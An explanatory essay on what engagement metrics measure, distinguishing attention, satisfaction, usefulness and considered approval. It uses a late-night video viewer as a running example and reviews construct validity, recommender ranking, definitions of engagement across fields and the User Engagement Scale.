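# What user engagement measures: attention, satisfaction, usefulness and approval

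## What does an engagement number tell you about a person?

Online services log what people do, such as which links they open, how long a video plays and whether they come back the next day. A count or duration from such a log is an *engagement metric*. Product teams use these metrics to compare designs, and recommender systems learn from them which post or video to show next. Researchers also study "user engagement" as a quality of experience, though fields define it differently. Lalmas, O'Brien and Yom-Tov write in their book *Measuring user engagement* that large-scale web analytics are powerful but leave out people's motives and circumstances.

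Suppose a viewer opens a video app at 11:10 p.m. to learn how to fix a dripping kitchen tap. After four minutes she has learned that it needs a new washer, but more videos start automatically and she watches for another 46 minutes. The next morning she wishes she had gone to bed instead, but the log shows only one 50-minute session.

That figure might be evidence about her *attention*, meaning whatever occupies a person's mind at a given moment, whether or not she chose it. The log probably comes closer to measuring this than anything else we might want to know about her evening, but it records how long the app was playing. She may have spent ten of those minutes texting her sister about the tap.

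*Satisfaction* is a person's own judgement, during or just after use, of how good the experience was. If the app had asked her at 11:14, she would probably have rated the experience highly. Her answer at 11:50 is harder to guess. People sit through clips they love, but they also sit through mediocre ones because the next might be better, so the same watch time can come with high or low satisfaction.

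*Usefulness* is how far a system got the person what she came for. (Information scientists often call this utility, which is easy to confuse with economists' utility, a number in a model that represents how good an outcome is for a person.) By this standard, the session was over at minute four, when she had what she came for. A clumsier tutorial that took twelve minutes to reach the washer would have been less useful to her because she would have needed eight more minutes.

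Her verdict in the morning is a matter of *considered approval*, which is whether a person, on reflection and with the relevant facts, endorses how she used the system. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on recommender systems, borrows Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are spontaneous wants such as the want for one more video, and second-order desires, which are desires about one's wants. At midnight the viewer may well have wanted another video and wished she didn't. The relevant facts matter too, because if she would have lain awake until one o'clock anyway, her regret rests partly on a mistake.

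Different people could produce the same log entry of 50 minutes watched. An apprentice plumber might watch 50 minutes of dull tutorials, learn a good deal and be glad of it the next day. Someone else might fall asleep after six minutes while autoplay keeps the videos running.

### From a count to a construct

Attention, satisfaction, usefulness and considered approval are all *constructs*, qualities that nobody can observe directly and that researchers have to infer from observable *indicators*. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the idea by comparing a person's height with her socioeconomic status. A researcher can measure height with a ruler after a few decisions, such as whether the person keeps her shoes on, but no such tool exists for socioeconomic status. The researcher might instead use income as a stand-in, or *proxy*. Income will rank a chief executive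 and a barista in the right order, but it will understate the status of an artist with a low income and a large inheritance, because wealth is part of the construct and income does not capture it.

Like height, session length by itself is easy to measure. Once engineers decide whether a video playing in a background tab counts, a query that returns 50 minutes will return 50 minutes again if they rerun it. Psychologists call this repeatability *reliability*, but a reliable number may still not mean what people take it to mean.

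*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account of that further problem. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he is told he has failed an exam (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the scores might equally reflect academic ambition. If the test measures anxiety, the scores should rise with friends' ratings of how tense the student is, and if ambition has nothing to do with the scores, they should be unrelated to his career aims. *Construct validity* is how far a measure reflects the construct it is said to measure, rather than some other one.

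The same distinction applies to engagement metrics. If a person's 50-minute sessions predict how many advertisements she will see next week, an advertising department can use that figure without any theory of what she thought or felt. Construct validity becomes an issue when a manager concludes from the same figure that she had a good evening. Cronbach and Meehl give a parallel example from animal research. Hours since feeding are easy to record, but a theorist of hunger will not equate them with hunger, because they leave out factors such as how much energy the animal has spent.

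*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out two requirements for showing that a measure captures what it is meant to. *Convergent validity* means that measures of the same thing agree, and their agreement is stronger evidence when their methods have less in common. *Discriminant validity* means that measures of different things do not agree too closely. If a proposed measure of satisfaction rises and falls in step with a measure of attention, it has probably failed to isolate satisfaction, however well it does on other tests.

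Campbell and Fiske's procedure is to measure several traits by several methods and correlate all the scores with each other. For the tap viewer and a few thousand others, the traits might be satisfaction and usefulness, and the methods a log and a questionnaire. Satisfaction as estimated from the log should then correlate with satisfaction as reported in the questionnaire. It should correlate less with usefulness as estimated from the log, even though those two estimates share a source. This last condition is demanding because the method itself affects the scores. In Campbell and Fiske's made-up example, two different traits correlate at 0.51 when the same method measures both, and at 0.22 when the methods differ.

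Clicks, minutes and return visits may all go up together, but this is weak confirmation of any one of them, which is easy to miss on a dashboard. They come from the same log, and anything that keeps people in an app for longer gives them more chances to click. Jacobs and Wallach give a similar warning about scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Two scores that both rely on arrest records will probably agree, and both will miss the crimes that led to no arrest.

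Researchers can start work on a measure without a perfect standard to check it against. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which people first judged by how hot things felt to the touch. People accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, then came to trust it over touch because it was steadier and fitted a theory of heat. A behavioural measure of satisfaction could in principle develop the same way, but it would first have to agree with something other than behaviour. Jacobs and Wallach add that construct validity is always a matter of degree, so it makes sense to ask how much support a particular interpretation of a metric has.

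### Reading choices as wishes

A service can skip most of this work by assuming that what people choose shows what they prefer. This assumption is called *revealed preference*, in contrast with *stated preference*, which is what people say they prefer when asked.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him that far. By his definition, the viewer preferred 46 more minutes of video to sleep, even though she regretted it. A service meant to please her has to rely on the looser, everyday idea that her choice is evidence of what she wants, and that evidence can be misleading.

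Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the risk with a party. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host, inferring that the guest wants more, refills it. The guest finishes that too and goes home wishing there had been fewer. The host meant well and had good data on consumption. Kleinberg and colleagues add that refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine, and on a poster about the same work they allow that the most-viewed calculus tutorial might be the best one. So the same inference can hold for one part of a session and fail for another. When the viewer searched for a dripping tap and picked a repair video, her choice was good evidence of what she wanted. Letting the eleventh clip run is much weaker evidence, because it required no action from her.

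Asking people doesn't easily solve the problem. The viewer might answer differently at 11:14, at midnight and at breakfast. Brown, citing psychological work, notes that people form some preferences only when asked about them.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) use behaviour more cautiously in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They observe that a user may reply to a post because it made her angry, click on it to find out more, or watch a video out of temptation. They therefore treat the value of a recommendation as a construct, V. They write the quantity a service should want as P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values the item given everything she did with it, so clicks and minutes count only as far as they change that probability.

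Some invented numbers show how little a session's length might change the probability that a viewer valued it, meaning that she approves of it on reflection. Suppose she approves of half her sessions, and 40% of those run past 45 minutes, compared with 30% of the rest. Learning that a session was long then raises the probability that she approves of it from 50% to 57% (0.20 divided by 0.35). If the two percentages were swapped, learning this would lower the probability to 43%. The log doesn't record approval, so it can't be used to determine which pair of percentages is right.

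### How a recommender learns from behaviour

A recommender influenced most of the viewer's 46 minutes. Brown, following Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, divides a recommender's work into four stages. Moderation removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts the remaining items, possibly millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking scores each of these, and re-ranking adjusts the order so that, for example, one creator does not fill the whole screen.

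Behaviour does most of its work in the ranking. The training data consist of past occasions on which the service showed somebody an item, together with what that person did next. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to those records: given this user, her history and this video, how likely is a click, and how long will she stay? Nobody has to label the video as good or bad, because the user's next action serves as the label. The service then combines the predictions into one number. Brown reproduces a simplified formula, in which P stands for probability and dwell time is the time a person spends on an item:

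Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

The formula includes subtractions because real platforms do not pursue engagement alone. In the rest of the formula, a one-in-five chance of a comment adds 0.6 to the score, and the same chance of a like adds 0.2. A grateful comment counts the same as a furious one. *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness* (2026) cautions that the likes and comments in its own data can express approval, criticism, correction or curiosity.

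Working systems operate in broadly the same way. The social network X released the code for its main feed on 20 January 2026, and the trade site PPC Land described it as a move from hand-made rules to learned predictions. PPC Land reported that the model uses a user's engagement history to estimate the probability of 15 actions, including replying, sharing, lingering on a post and blocking its author. Another of the 15 is pressing "not interested", which is about the closest any of them comes to a stated preference.

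Training of this kind relies on the assumption that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value, which *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls imperfect. Testing usually relies on the same assumption. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way to evaluate recommenders is to check their predictions against clicks and similar records, as if these were the truth about satisfaction. A model that correctly predicts that the tap viewer will stay until midnight passes such a test, even though she regrets staying. Training on the same basis affects what she sees the following night.

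### One word for several things

In Brown's formula, the quantity labelled "Value" is calculated mostly from predicted behaviour. This label can lead to what psychologists call the *jingle fallacy*, which Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, define as assuming that two measures with the same label are equivalent when they capture distinct things. Their example is "orderliness", a label that covers both "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything". A spontaneous person with a tidy desk would answer the two very differently. The converse mistake, the *jangle fallacy*, is to assume that two labels refer to different things when the underlying measure is the same, as may happen with "grit" and "conscientiousness".

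Montag and Elhai (2026) note in *The jingle jangle fallacy in digital well-being research is hindering scientific progress* that some people understand "excessive technology use" as many hours online, while others understand it as compulsive use. Two studies of excessive use could therefore be about different behaviour.

"Engagement" is at least as open to this confusion. It can mean the 50 minutes in the log, the viewer's absorption in what she was watching, or her liking for the app, and someone reading "the redesign increased engagement" can switch between these meanings without noticing. *Beyond redundancy*, a 2026 paper on the spread of constructs in psychology, observes that researchers have paid more attention to jangle (different names for the same thing) than to jingle (the same name for different things), partly because standard statistical tools are good at finding redundancy.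 A table of correlations shows when two scales with different names have nearly identical scores, but it may not show when one name covers two different things, particularly if a service has recorded only one of them.

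## How do different fields define engagement?

Researchers who study user engagement do not agree on what it means. In *What is User Engagement?*, Jansen, Guan and colleagues (2025) collected 241 articles from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and found definitions in 181 of them. They used a language model to score how similar in meaning each pair of definitions was, from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of the pairs scored below 0.5. These scores depend partly on wording, and the 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary. But the definitions also varied when Jansen and colleagues read them. They found that 63% mention what the user does, 57% what the user feels and 28% what the user thinks. Doherty and Doherty (2019), in *Engagement in HCI*, had already counted 102 definitions in 351 articles.

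### Doing, feeling and thinking at school

Definitions of engagement usually combine behaviour, feeling and thought. In *A practical approach to measuring user engagement*, O'Brien, Cairns and Hall (2018) trace this combination to research on schools. The term was once rare in that research, and a 1985 review found only two studies that used it, according to Appleton and colleagues (2008) in *Student engagement with school*.

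Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris (2004), in *School Engagement*, review what was by then a large literature and connect its growth to worries about bored pupils and high dropout rates. The law could make children attend school but not care about learning. Fredricks and colleagues found that researchers used "engagement" for the interest that seemed to be missing, and that they meant three things by it.

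*Behavioural engagement* is participation, such as following the rules, asking questions in class or joining the student council. *Emotional engagement*, which other authors call *affective*, covers a pupil's reactions to teachers, classmates and lessons, such as interest, boredom or anxiety, and whether she feels she belongs. *Cognitive engagement* is mental investment. A pupil who works at a proof until she sees why it holds is more cognitively engaged than one who memorises it for the test.

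A child can show one kind of engagement without the others. A boy may hand in every worksheet on time while bored and learning by rote. Fredricks and colleagues still wanted to study the kinds together, because they affect one another within the same child, but they acknowledged that this had caused confusion. Researchers counted "effort" as both behavioural and cognitive, although finishing the homework is different from trying to understand it. A survey might show that a pupil was happy at school without showing whether she liked the maths or her friends.

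O'Brien and colleagues explain how this division applies to computer use. Emotional engagement is a user's reaction to the system, its content or other users, and it can include frustration or shock. Cognitive engagement is the mental effort a task demands, given the user's skill. Behavioural engagement includes clicks, searches, and how often and how long someone uses the system. This is a looser kind of participation than a pupil's, because usage time can accumulate even when the user is asleep.

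### Workers, customers and users

Kahn, who in 1990 published the first scholarly article on engagement at work, defined it as people "harnessing" their selves to their work roles and expressing themselves physically, mentally and emotionally in the job. Schaufeli (2013), in *What is Engagement?*, notes that few empirical studies have used this definition. Most academic research uses one that he and three colleagues published in 2002, which describes work engagement as a "positive, fulfilling, work related state of mind" made up of vigour, dedication and absorption. Vigour means having energy and persisting when the work gets difficult. Dedication means finding the work significant and feeling enthusiasm and pride in it. Absorption means concentrating so happily that time passes quickly and it is hard to stop.

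Schaufeli treats engagement and burnout as separate constructs that tend to move in opposite directions. The burnout researchers Maslach and Leiter put the two at opposite ends of a single scale, so anyone high on one must be low on the other.

Consultancies have used the word more loosely. For the firm Hewitt, engaged employees speak well of their employer, want to stay and put in extra effort. Gallup sells a 12-question engagement survey, and Schaufeli reports that its scores correlate at 0.91 with a single question about job satisfaction, after correcting for measurement error. That looks like the jangle fallacy, in which two names for nearly the same thing are taken to mean different things. But in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, engagement correlated at only 0.39 to 0.54 with job satisfaction, job involvement and commitment to the organisation. Schaufeli has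 a stake in separating engagement from satisfaction, but his explanation is plausible. He describes satisfaction as close to having had enough, and engagement as a drive to do more. On that account, the viewer with the dripping tap had good reason to close the app at 11:14, when she was probably satisfied.

In marketing, people engage with a brand. *The Concept and Components of Engagement in Different Domains Applied to eHealth* (2020), a review of 69 papers from several fields, covers 12 on customer engagement and finds a new definition in almost every one. Most of these definitions use the same three parts as the school researchers. Brodie, Hollebeek and colleagues did so in 2011, and in a separate paper that year Hollebeek named the main themes immersion, passion and activation. The different object matters more than the different labels, because a customer can engage with a brand without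 using anything. In *From Attention to Participation*, Miquel Ribé (2017) says brand engagement extends from regular use to recommending the brand to others. If the viewer tells her sister that the app is the place to go for repairs, a marketer could call that engagement, though her session log would not show it.

Miquel Ribé argues that two uses of "engagement" have come together on the web. Since the early 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction had used the word for being attentive to a program and enjoying it, while social scientists used it for taking part, as in "civic engagement". Social media companies then began counting votes, comments and shares, which are forms of participation. A 2011 definition by Attfield, Kazai, Lalmas and Piwowarski, quoted by Jansen and colleagues, is broad enough to cover both uses. It describes an "emotional, cognitive and behavioural connection"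 between a user and a resource, at one moment and possibly over time. Miquel Ribé defines engagement even more broadly, as whatever quality keeps the connection between a user and a product active. The minimum response he requires is attention, so a viewer who has fallen asleep is no longer engaged, but one who stares at the screen without pleasure still is.

### From the first glance to the return visit

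In *What is User Engagement?*, O'Brien and Toms (2008) describe engagement as an episode with a beginning, a middle and an end. They interviewed 17 people in two Canadian cities who shopped online, searched the web, watched webcasts or played video games, and asked each to recall a recent time they had felt engaged.

An episode starts at a *point of engagement*, when something on the screen catches a person's interest or fits what she came for. Attractive design, novelty or her own motivation can trigger it, and she also needs to feel that she has time. Some interviewees had a definite goal, such as buying a product, while others wanted something to share with friends or were open to being entertained. One was tidying her office with a recorded webcast playing when something in it caught her interest.

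During *sustained engagement*, the user's attention and interest have to last. New material helps, up to a point, as do a sense of control and feedback showing that the system has registered her actions. She also needs the right amount of challenge, which varied between interviewees. Shoppers and searchers wanted everything to be easy, webcast viewers wanted simple controls but demanding content, and gamers wanted a game that got harder as they got better. People described this stage as enjoyable and often said that time had passed quickly. O'Brien and Toms distinguish it from *flow*, a state of complete absorption, because they think people can be engaged while multitasking, although some interviewees said multitasking had kept them from becoming engaged at all.

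*Disengagement* happens when the person decides to stop or something interrupts her. The interviewees mentioned tired eyes, boredom, other work, a kitchen timer and faulty software. Stopping can feel good if she got what she wanted, or bad if she is frustrated, overloaded with information or unsure of her choice. Several interviewees felt guilty about what they had put off.

The user may then *re-engage*, within minutes or much later. The attributes that started the first episode can start another, and good past experience, convenience and discounts also bring people back. One gamer liked returning to a simulation game to see what had happened while she was away.

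The model divides the tap viewer's 50 minutes differently from the log. Her first episode began with a goal and ended four minutes later when she achieved it. She may then have had several short episodes, each starting when a new clip caught her interest, and been barely engaged between them. O'Brien and Toms mention that a website can be so engaging that people abandon their original task, but she had finished hers. Autoplay also complicates the model's last stage, because the people interviewed returned when something drew them back, whereas autoplay starts the next video even if nothing has drawn the viewer back.

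The evidence for the model is suggestive. People who are asked for a time when they felt engaged tend to pick a memorable one, and most of these 17 were under 35 and highly educated. O'Brien and Toms also had a list of attributes from earlier research before the interviews, which they acknowledge may have influenced how they sorted the answers. Jansen and colleagues know of no study that has tested the four stages. *The Concept and Components of Engagement in Different Domains Applied to eHealth* also objects that the model mixes causes of engagement with engagement itself. An attractive screen may well help to engage someone, but it is odd to call the screen's appearance part of that person's engagement.

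### Is behaviour part of engagement or a sign of it?

Schaufeli is similarly wary of including behaviour in the definition. He defines work engagement as an experience, with job conditions among its causes and good performance among its effects. An employee may feel engaged yet show no initiative because the job doesn't allow it, so the feeling and the behaviour need separate names. He contrasts this with a 2008 framework by Macey and Schneider that includes personality, state of mind and behaviour. Saks criticised that framework for turning engagement into an umbrella term for whatever one wants it to be.

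Miquel Ribé criticises O'Brien and Toms for leaving participation out of their list of attributes of engagement, and points out that researchers who adopt their framework often measure behaviour anyway. His case is strongest for sites such as Wikipedia, which depend on people editing articles, because it would be strange to call someone an engaged editor if she felt absorbed by the site but never edited it.

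Watching videos is different because it takes little effort. If behaviour is part of engagement, the viewer's 50 minutes make her engaged to some degree by definition, whatever she was thinking or feeling. If behaviour is only a sign of engagement, researchers have to show that long sessions go with the right state of mind, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a long time on a task can also mean that a person is lost or frustrated. Many researchers skip this step. Of the 222 articles in Jansen and colleagues' review that measured engagement, 92 relied only on records of activity and another 82 relied only on self-reports.

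### Does engagement have to be positive?

Schaufeli's definition includes the word "positive", and Lalmas and colleagues define user engagement by the positive aspects of using an application, in particular the desire to use it longer and repeatedly. Fredricks and colleagues include negative reactions under emotional engagement. These definitions may conflict less than they seem to, since a bored pupil can still score low on a scale that covers boredom. Anger is harder to place, because a user who spends an hour arguing with strangers is attentive, active and far from indifferent, but whether she counts as highly engaged depends on the definition.

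If engagement must be positive, whether the tap viewer was engaged depends on how she felt while watching the clips. If she was bored by 11:30 and kept watching out of inertia, her engagement ended before the session did. If she was enjoying herself and wanted more, she fits Lalmas and colleagues' definition very well, and her regret the next morning doesn't change that. "Positive" here means pleasant or wanted at the time, so she can be engaged without approving, on reflection, of how she spent the time.

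The gamers O'Brien and Toms interviewed seemed to find it harder to stop than the other interviewees did, and the researchers ask when, if ever, intense engagement turns into addiction. Even Schaufeli's concept of absorption includes difficulty detaching oneself from work. Jansen and colleagues find that some researchers treat engagement as a goal to maximise, while others treat it as compulsive use to reduce.

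### A state or a relationship?

Most fields in the 2020 review treat engagement as a state, though almost all also describe a process of becoming engaged and disengaged. Fredricks and colleagues say engagement can be brief and tied to a situation, or stable over years. Attfield and colleagues leave its duration open with the phrase "possibly over time". Marketers who study brand loyalty need engagement to mean something lasting.

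If engagement is a state, the viewer may have gone in and out of it several times before midnight, and the evening's total watch time doesn't show this. If it is a lasting relationship, one evening is little evidence of it. She may have been engaged for most of the night, but if she deletes the app at breakfast, the relationship is over. Her neighbour opens the same app only twice a year, when something in the house breaks, but he finds the right video in five minutes and wouldn't think of looking elsewhere. He adds few minutes to the app's watch time, but his relationship with it is probably stronger than hers.

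## Can engagement be measured by asking people about it?

A log records what people did, so the obvious way to learn what they thought and felt is to ask them. The User Engagement Scale (UES) is a questionnaire that does this, and by 2016 more than forty published studies had used at least part of it. O'Brien and Toms describe how they made it in *The development and evaluation of a survey to measure user engagement* (2010). They accepted that people's answers are less objective than heart rates or eye movements, but nobody knew how to infer a person's state of mind from those measurements.

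### Building the scale

O'Brien and Toms began with 459 candidate statements, 109 from existing questionnaires and 350 from the transcripts of their earlier interviews. They worked with an outside researcher to remove duplicates and statements that suited only some kinds of software, which left 186. After two small trials, they had 123.

In May 2007, 440 people recalled the last time they had shopped online and rated each of the 123 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). O'Brien and Toms dropped most of the statements that nearly everyone agreed with, because these were no use for distinguishing between shoppers. They also dropped statements whose ratings did not fit with those of similar statements, and used factor analysis to group the remaining 49.

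*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or *factors*, that would explain why some answers go together. Suppose people who say they lost track of time also tend to say they felt absorbed, but neither answer is closely related to whether they found the site confusing. One factor could then account for the first two answers and another for the third. A statement's *loading* measures how closely the answers to it follow a factor, from 0 (not at all) to 1 or −1 (perfectly). When the factors are uncorrelated, the square of the loading is the share of the *variance* (the spread in people's answers) that the factor explains, so a factor explains about half the variance in a statement with a loading of 0.7. *Exploratory* analysis lets every statement load on every factor, while *confirmatory* analysis tests a grouping that the researchers chose beforehand. In both, the researchers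 name the factors, and a name such as "focused attention" is their interpretation of what the answers have in common.

The analysis and a final trim left 31 statements in six groups. *Focused attention* was about losing track of time and surroundings, *perceived usability* about frustration, effort and control, and *aesthetics* about how the site looked. *Endurability* covered whether shopping there was worthwhile and whether the person would recommend it, *novelty* covered curiosity, and *felt involvement* covered being drawn in and having fun. For a second survey, an online bookseller emailed 10,000 customers who had bought something in the previous three months, and 802 answered. O'Brien and Toms found the same six groups in the answers. Because the survey went only to recent buyers, it missed people who had given up on the site without buying.

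### From six factors to four

Studies of Facebook users, gamers, news readers and searchers later kept finding four factors, so O'Brien and colleagues reanalysed both shopping surveys in 2018 with newer statistical methods. One of these, *parallel analysis*, compares the real answers with random ones to see how many factors stand out from chance. It pointed to four factors in both surveys. In the first survey, a four-factor model explained 49% of the variance and a six-factor model only 34%. (Such figures can leave out variance that overlapping factors share, which is probably why six factors explained less than four.)

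The two surveys did not produce the same four factors, however. In the first, most of the novelty statements grouped with focused attention, and felt involvement grouped with usability. In the second, focused attention, usability and aesthetics each formed a clear factor, and most of the other statements formed a loose fourth. O'Brien and colleagues combined endurability, novelty and felt involvement into *reward*, partly because all three seemed to concern a valued experience, so this factor depends partly on how they interpreted the statements.

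Researchers have also chosen different names for the reward factor. O'Brien and Cairns (2015), in *An empirical evaluation of the User Engagement Scale (UES)*, report that Wiebe and colleagues found a similar fourth factor among gamers and called it "satisfaction". O'Brien and Cairns objected that user satisfaction already had its own research history, and proposed "hedonic engagement" instead. Much the same statements have therefore been labelled reward, satisfaction and hedonic engagement, and anyone who treats reward and satisfaction as different things because their names differ risks committing the jangle fallacy.

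### Twelve statements about one evening

O'Brien and colleagues also produced a 12-statement short form, the UES-SF, with three statements for each factor. They left out the statement about fun because they thought fun was not always a sign of engagement. In the second shopping survey, scores on each short subscale correlated at 0.81 or higher with scores on the statements they had left out. (The long form printed in their article has 30 statements. The missing one, about feeling interested, is in the short form.)

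Suppose the viewer with the dripping tap fills in the short form at 11:50 p.m., just before her 50 minutes end. The three usability statements describe problems, so the researcher reverses those answers by subtracting each from 6.

| Subscale | One of its three statements | Her three answers | Score | Nearest construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused attention | "I was absorbed in this experience" | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | Attention |
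| Perceived usability | "Using this app was taxing" | 1, 1, 2, reversed to 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | Usefulness, in part |
| Aesthetic appeal | "This app was attractive" | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 | None, though it may add to satisfaction |
| Reward | "My experience was rewarding" | 2, 2, 4 | 2.67 | Satisfaction, with some usefulness |

Her 12 scores add up to 45, so her overall engagement score is 45 divided by 12, or 3.75. If the researcher forgot to reverse the usability answers, the score would be 2.92.

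None of the subscales matches one of the four constructs exactly. Focused attention comes closest, but it measures how absorbed people remember being over the whole session, and attention can shift from moment to moment. Someone who concentrated hard on a dull tutorial while watching the clock would score low on it. Perceived usability is about effort and confusion, but an app can be easy to use without ever explaining how to fix a tap. The long form has a usability statement closer to usefulness, about being unable to do some of the things one needed to do.

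The Reward score combines answers about different things. The viewer gave 4 for feeling interested but only 2 for finding the session worthwhile, and the average of 2.67 hides that difference. The "worthwhile" statement is also the closest the short form comes to measuring considered approval, but she responds to it before she has had time to reflect and before she knows how tired she will be in the morning. No statement on the scale is about whether she endorses how she used the app.

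### One quantity or four?

The apprentice plumber who watched 50 minutes of dull tutorials might give the same answers about usability and looks, but score 2.33 for focused attention and 4.67 for reward. His overall score would also be 3.75. Whether they were equally engaged depends on whether the overall score measures one thing.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fitting a single factor to all the statements. In the first shopping survey, the factor explained about 37% of the variance, but only one of the seven focused-attention statements had a loading above 0.3, so the factor had little to do with losing track of time. In the bookseller's survey, a single factor explained 50% of the variance, and every statement loaded on it except one about curiosity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these customers had come to buy something, so curiosity had not kept them on the site.

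A further test used new data from 344 people who had searched a large catalogue of books in experiments run over three years. One task was to choose five books for a month on a desert island. Another was to browse until "completely and utterly bored", even though participants were then asked how engaged they had been.

This time they fitted a *bifactor model*, in which each answer depends on a general factor shared by all the statements, a specific factor shared only by statements in the same subscale, and a remainder. The general factor explained about 50% of the variance in answers to the statement that using the system was worthwhile, and the reward factor another 16%. For the statement that time "just slipped away", the general factor explained only 4% and the focused-attention factor 45%.

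Using the same model, O'Brien and colleagues report a reliability of 0.88, which means that the general and specific factors together account for 88% of the variance in people's total scores. The general factor alone accounts for 45%, about half of the explained variance. The researchers conclude that a good single notion of engagement underlies the scale, and that each subscale adds something distinct.

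The figure of 0.45 is probably too low. In the published results, the usability statements load negatively on the general factor, apparently because a high score on them meant difficulty, so they cancel part of what the other statements contribute. The general factor's share is the square of its summed loadings, divided by the variance of the total score. With the usability loadings negative, the summed loadings are about 8.0 and the variance is about 138, which gives 0.46, close to the published figure. Reversing the usability scores, as the scale's own instructions require, raises the summed loadings to about 13.2 and the variance to about 248. The general factor's share is then about 0.70, and the overall reliability is about 0.93.

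This correction helps O'Brien and colleagues' case, because most of the variance in a properly scored total then comes from a single source. But that source may not be engagement. The reward statements have an average loading of 0.53 on the general factor, compared with only 0.32 for the focused-attention statements, so the factor may be closer to general liking. People who enjoyed a session may also rate the screen design more highly, and some people agree with whatever they read. Either tendency would make answers rise and fall together, and the bifactor model cannot distinguish between these explanations.

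The weak correlations between some subscales are a reason not to rely on the total score. Focused attention and usability correlated at 0.18 and 0.25 in the shopping surveys, and at −0.03 when O'Brien and Cairns had 91 British students browse news sites. People who found a site easy to use were therefore only slightly more likely, if at all, to be absorbed in it, yet the total adds the two scores together. A redesign that made an app easier to use but less absorbing could leave the total unchanged.

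The total score can have high reliability even when some subscales don't. *Engagement and Effectiveness of a Healthy-Coping Intervention via Chatbot for University Students* used an Italian translation of the short form and reported Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently people answer a set of statements. Alpha was 0.83 for the total, which is usually considered good, but only 0.52 for aesthetic appeal and 0.66 for both usability and focused attention. Alpha tends to rise as a scale gets longer, so all 12 statements together can look consistent when some of the three-statement subscales do not. O'Brien and colleagues recommend reporting a mean for each subscale, although they also give a formula for the total.

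### Causes and ingredients

How to interpret the total also depends on the direction of causation between the construct and the answers. In a *reflective* measure, the construct causes the answers. For example, being absorbed leads the viewer to agree both that she lost herself and that the time slipped away. The two answers should therefore correlate, and removing one statement makes the measure less precise without changing what it measures.

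In a *formative* measure, the indicators make up the construct, as income, education and occupation might make up socioeconomic status. A pay rise improves a woman's socioeconomic status without giving her a degree, so the indicators need not correlate. But removing one changes what the measure is about.

Each UES subscale looks reflective, except perhaps reward, but the total looks more formative. Being engaged doesn't make a screen attractive, even if an engaged user is inclined to think it is. In O'Brien and Toms's model of the bookseller data, aesthetics and novelty influence attention and involvement, and involvement influences endurability. If the model is right, the six groups are partly causes of one another, so they are unlikely to be interchangeable signs of a single state.

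Researchers sometimes mix the two kinds of measure. O'Brien and colleagues use reflective reasoning when they look for a general factor behind all the answers. They also warn that using only one subscale measures a component of engagement, not engagement itself, which is closer to formative reasoning. *The cuter, the better?*, a study of why people buy AI voice assistants, uses a different questionnaire and models user engagement as a "second-order reflective construct" with cognitive, affective and behavioural parts.

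The difference affects what counts as evidence for a total score. High correlations support a reflective measure, but they don't justify a formative one, whose components and weights have to be defended. The short form weights its four subscales equally. Factor analysis doesn't show that an attractive screen should count as much as a worthwhile session, and a company that sells tax software might reasonably weight them differently.

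### The ugly websites

If a scale measures how attractive a website looks, making the website ugly should lower the score. Warnock and Lalmas (2015), in *An Exploration of Cursor tracking Data*, tested this with 325 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Some used Wikipedia and others BBC News. About half saw the site much as usual, and the rest saw a version with yellow Comic Sans text on a dark blue background, red links, flashing advertisements and menus that were hard to see until the cursor passed over them. Everyone then answered questions adapted from the UES.

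Participants did not rate the ugly versions detectably lower on aesthetics, but they had noticed the difference. In an optional comment box, they left 53 negative remarks about the ugly versions, such as "Comic sans is a horrible font," and only one about the normal versions. Warnock and Lalmas concluded that the questionnaire data might be unreliable, and suggested that participants had nothing to compare the site with because each saw only one version.

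O'Brien and colleagues replied that the participants lived in the United States and probably knew Wikipedia better than the BBC's site, so they could tell when Wikipedia broke its usual conventions. Familiarity might explain why BBC News scored higher than Wikipedia overall, but not the missing effect. If familiarity made the ugliness easier to notice, the ugly version should have lowered Wikipedia's score more than the BBC's, but Warnock and Lalmas found no such difference. Also, 23 of the 53 complaints were about the BBC's site.

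The aesthetics questions do detect some differences. When O'Brien and Cairns presented news stories to 83 people as video, audio or text, video scored 4.9 out of 7 for aesthetics and a plain transcript 2.8. Each person experienced only one format, which weakens the explanation that people need something to compare with. But a transcript has almost nothing to look at, so this was an easy test, and it is less certain that the scale would detect an ordinary redesign of a page. Focused attention did not differ reliably between the formats.

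### Answers compared with behaviour and the body

Warnock and Lalmas also recorded how participants used the mouse, including cursor speed, click rate and pause length. None of their five measures correlated with the questionnaire answers. They think the measures were too simple and cite work by Arapakis and colleagues in which more complex mouse gestures did correlate with focused attention and emotion.

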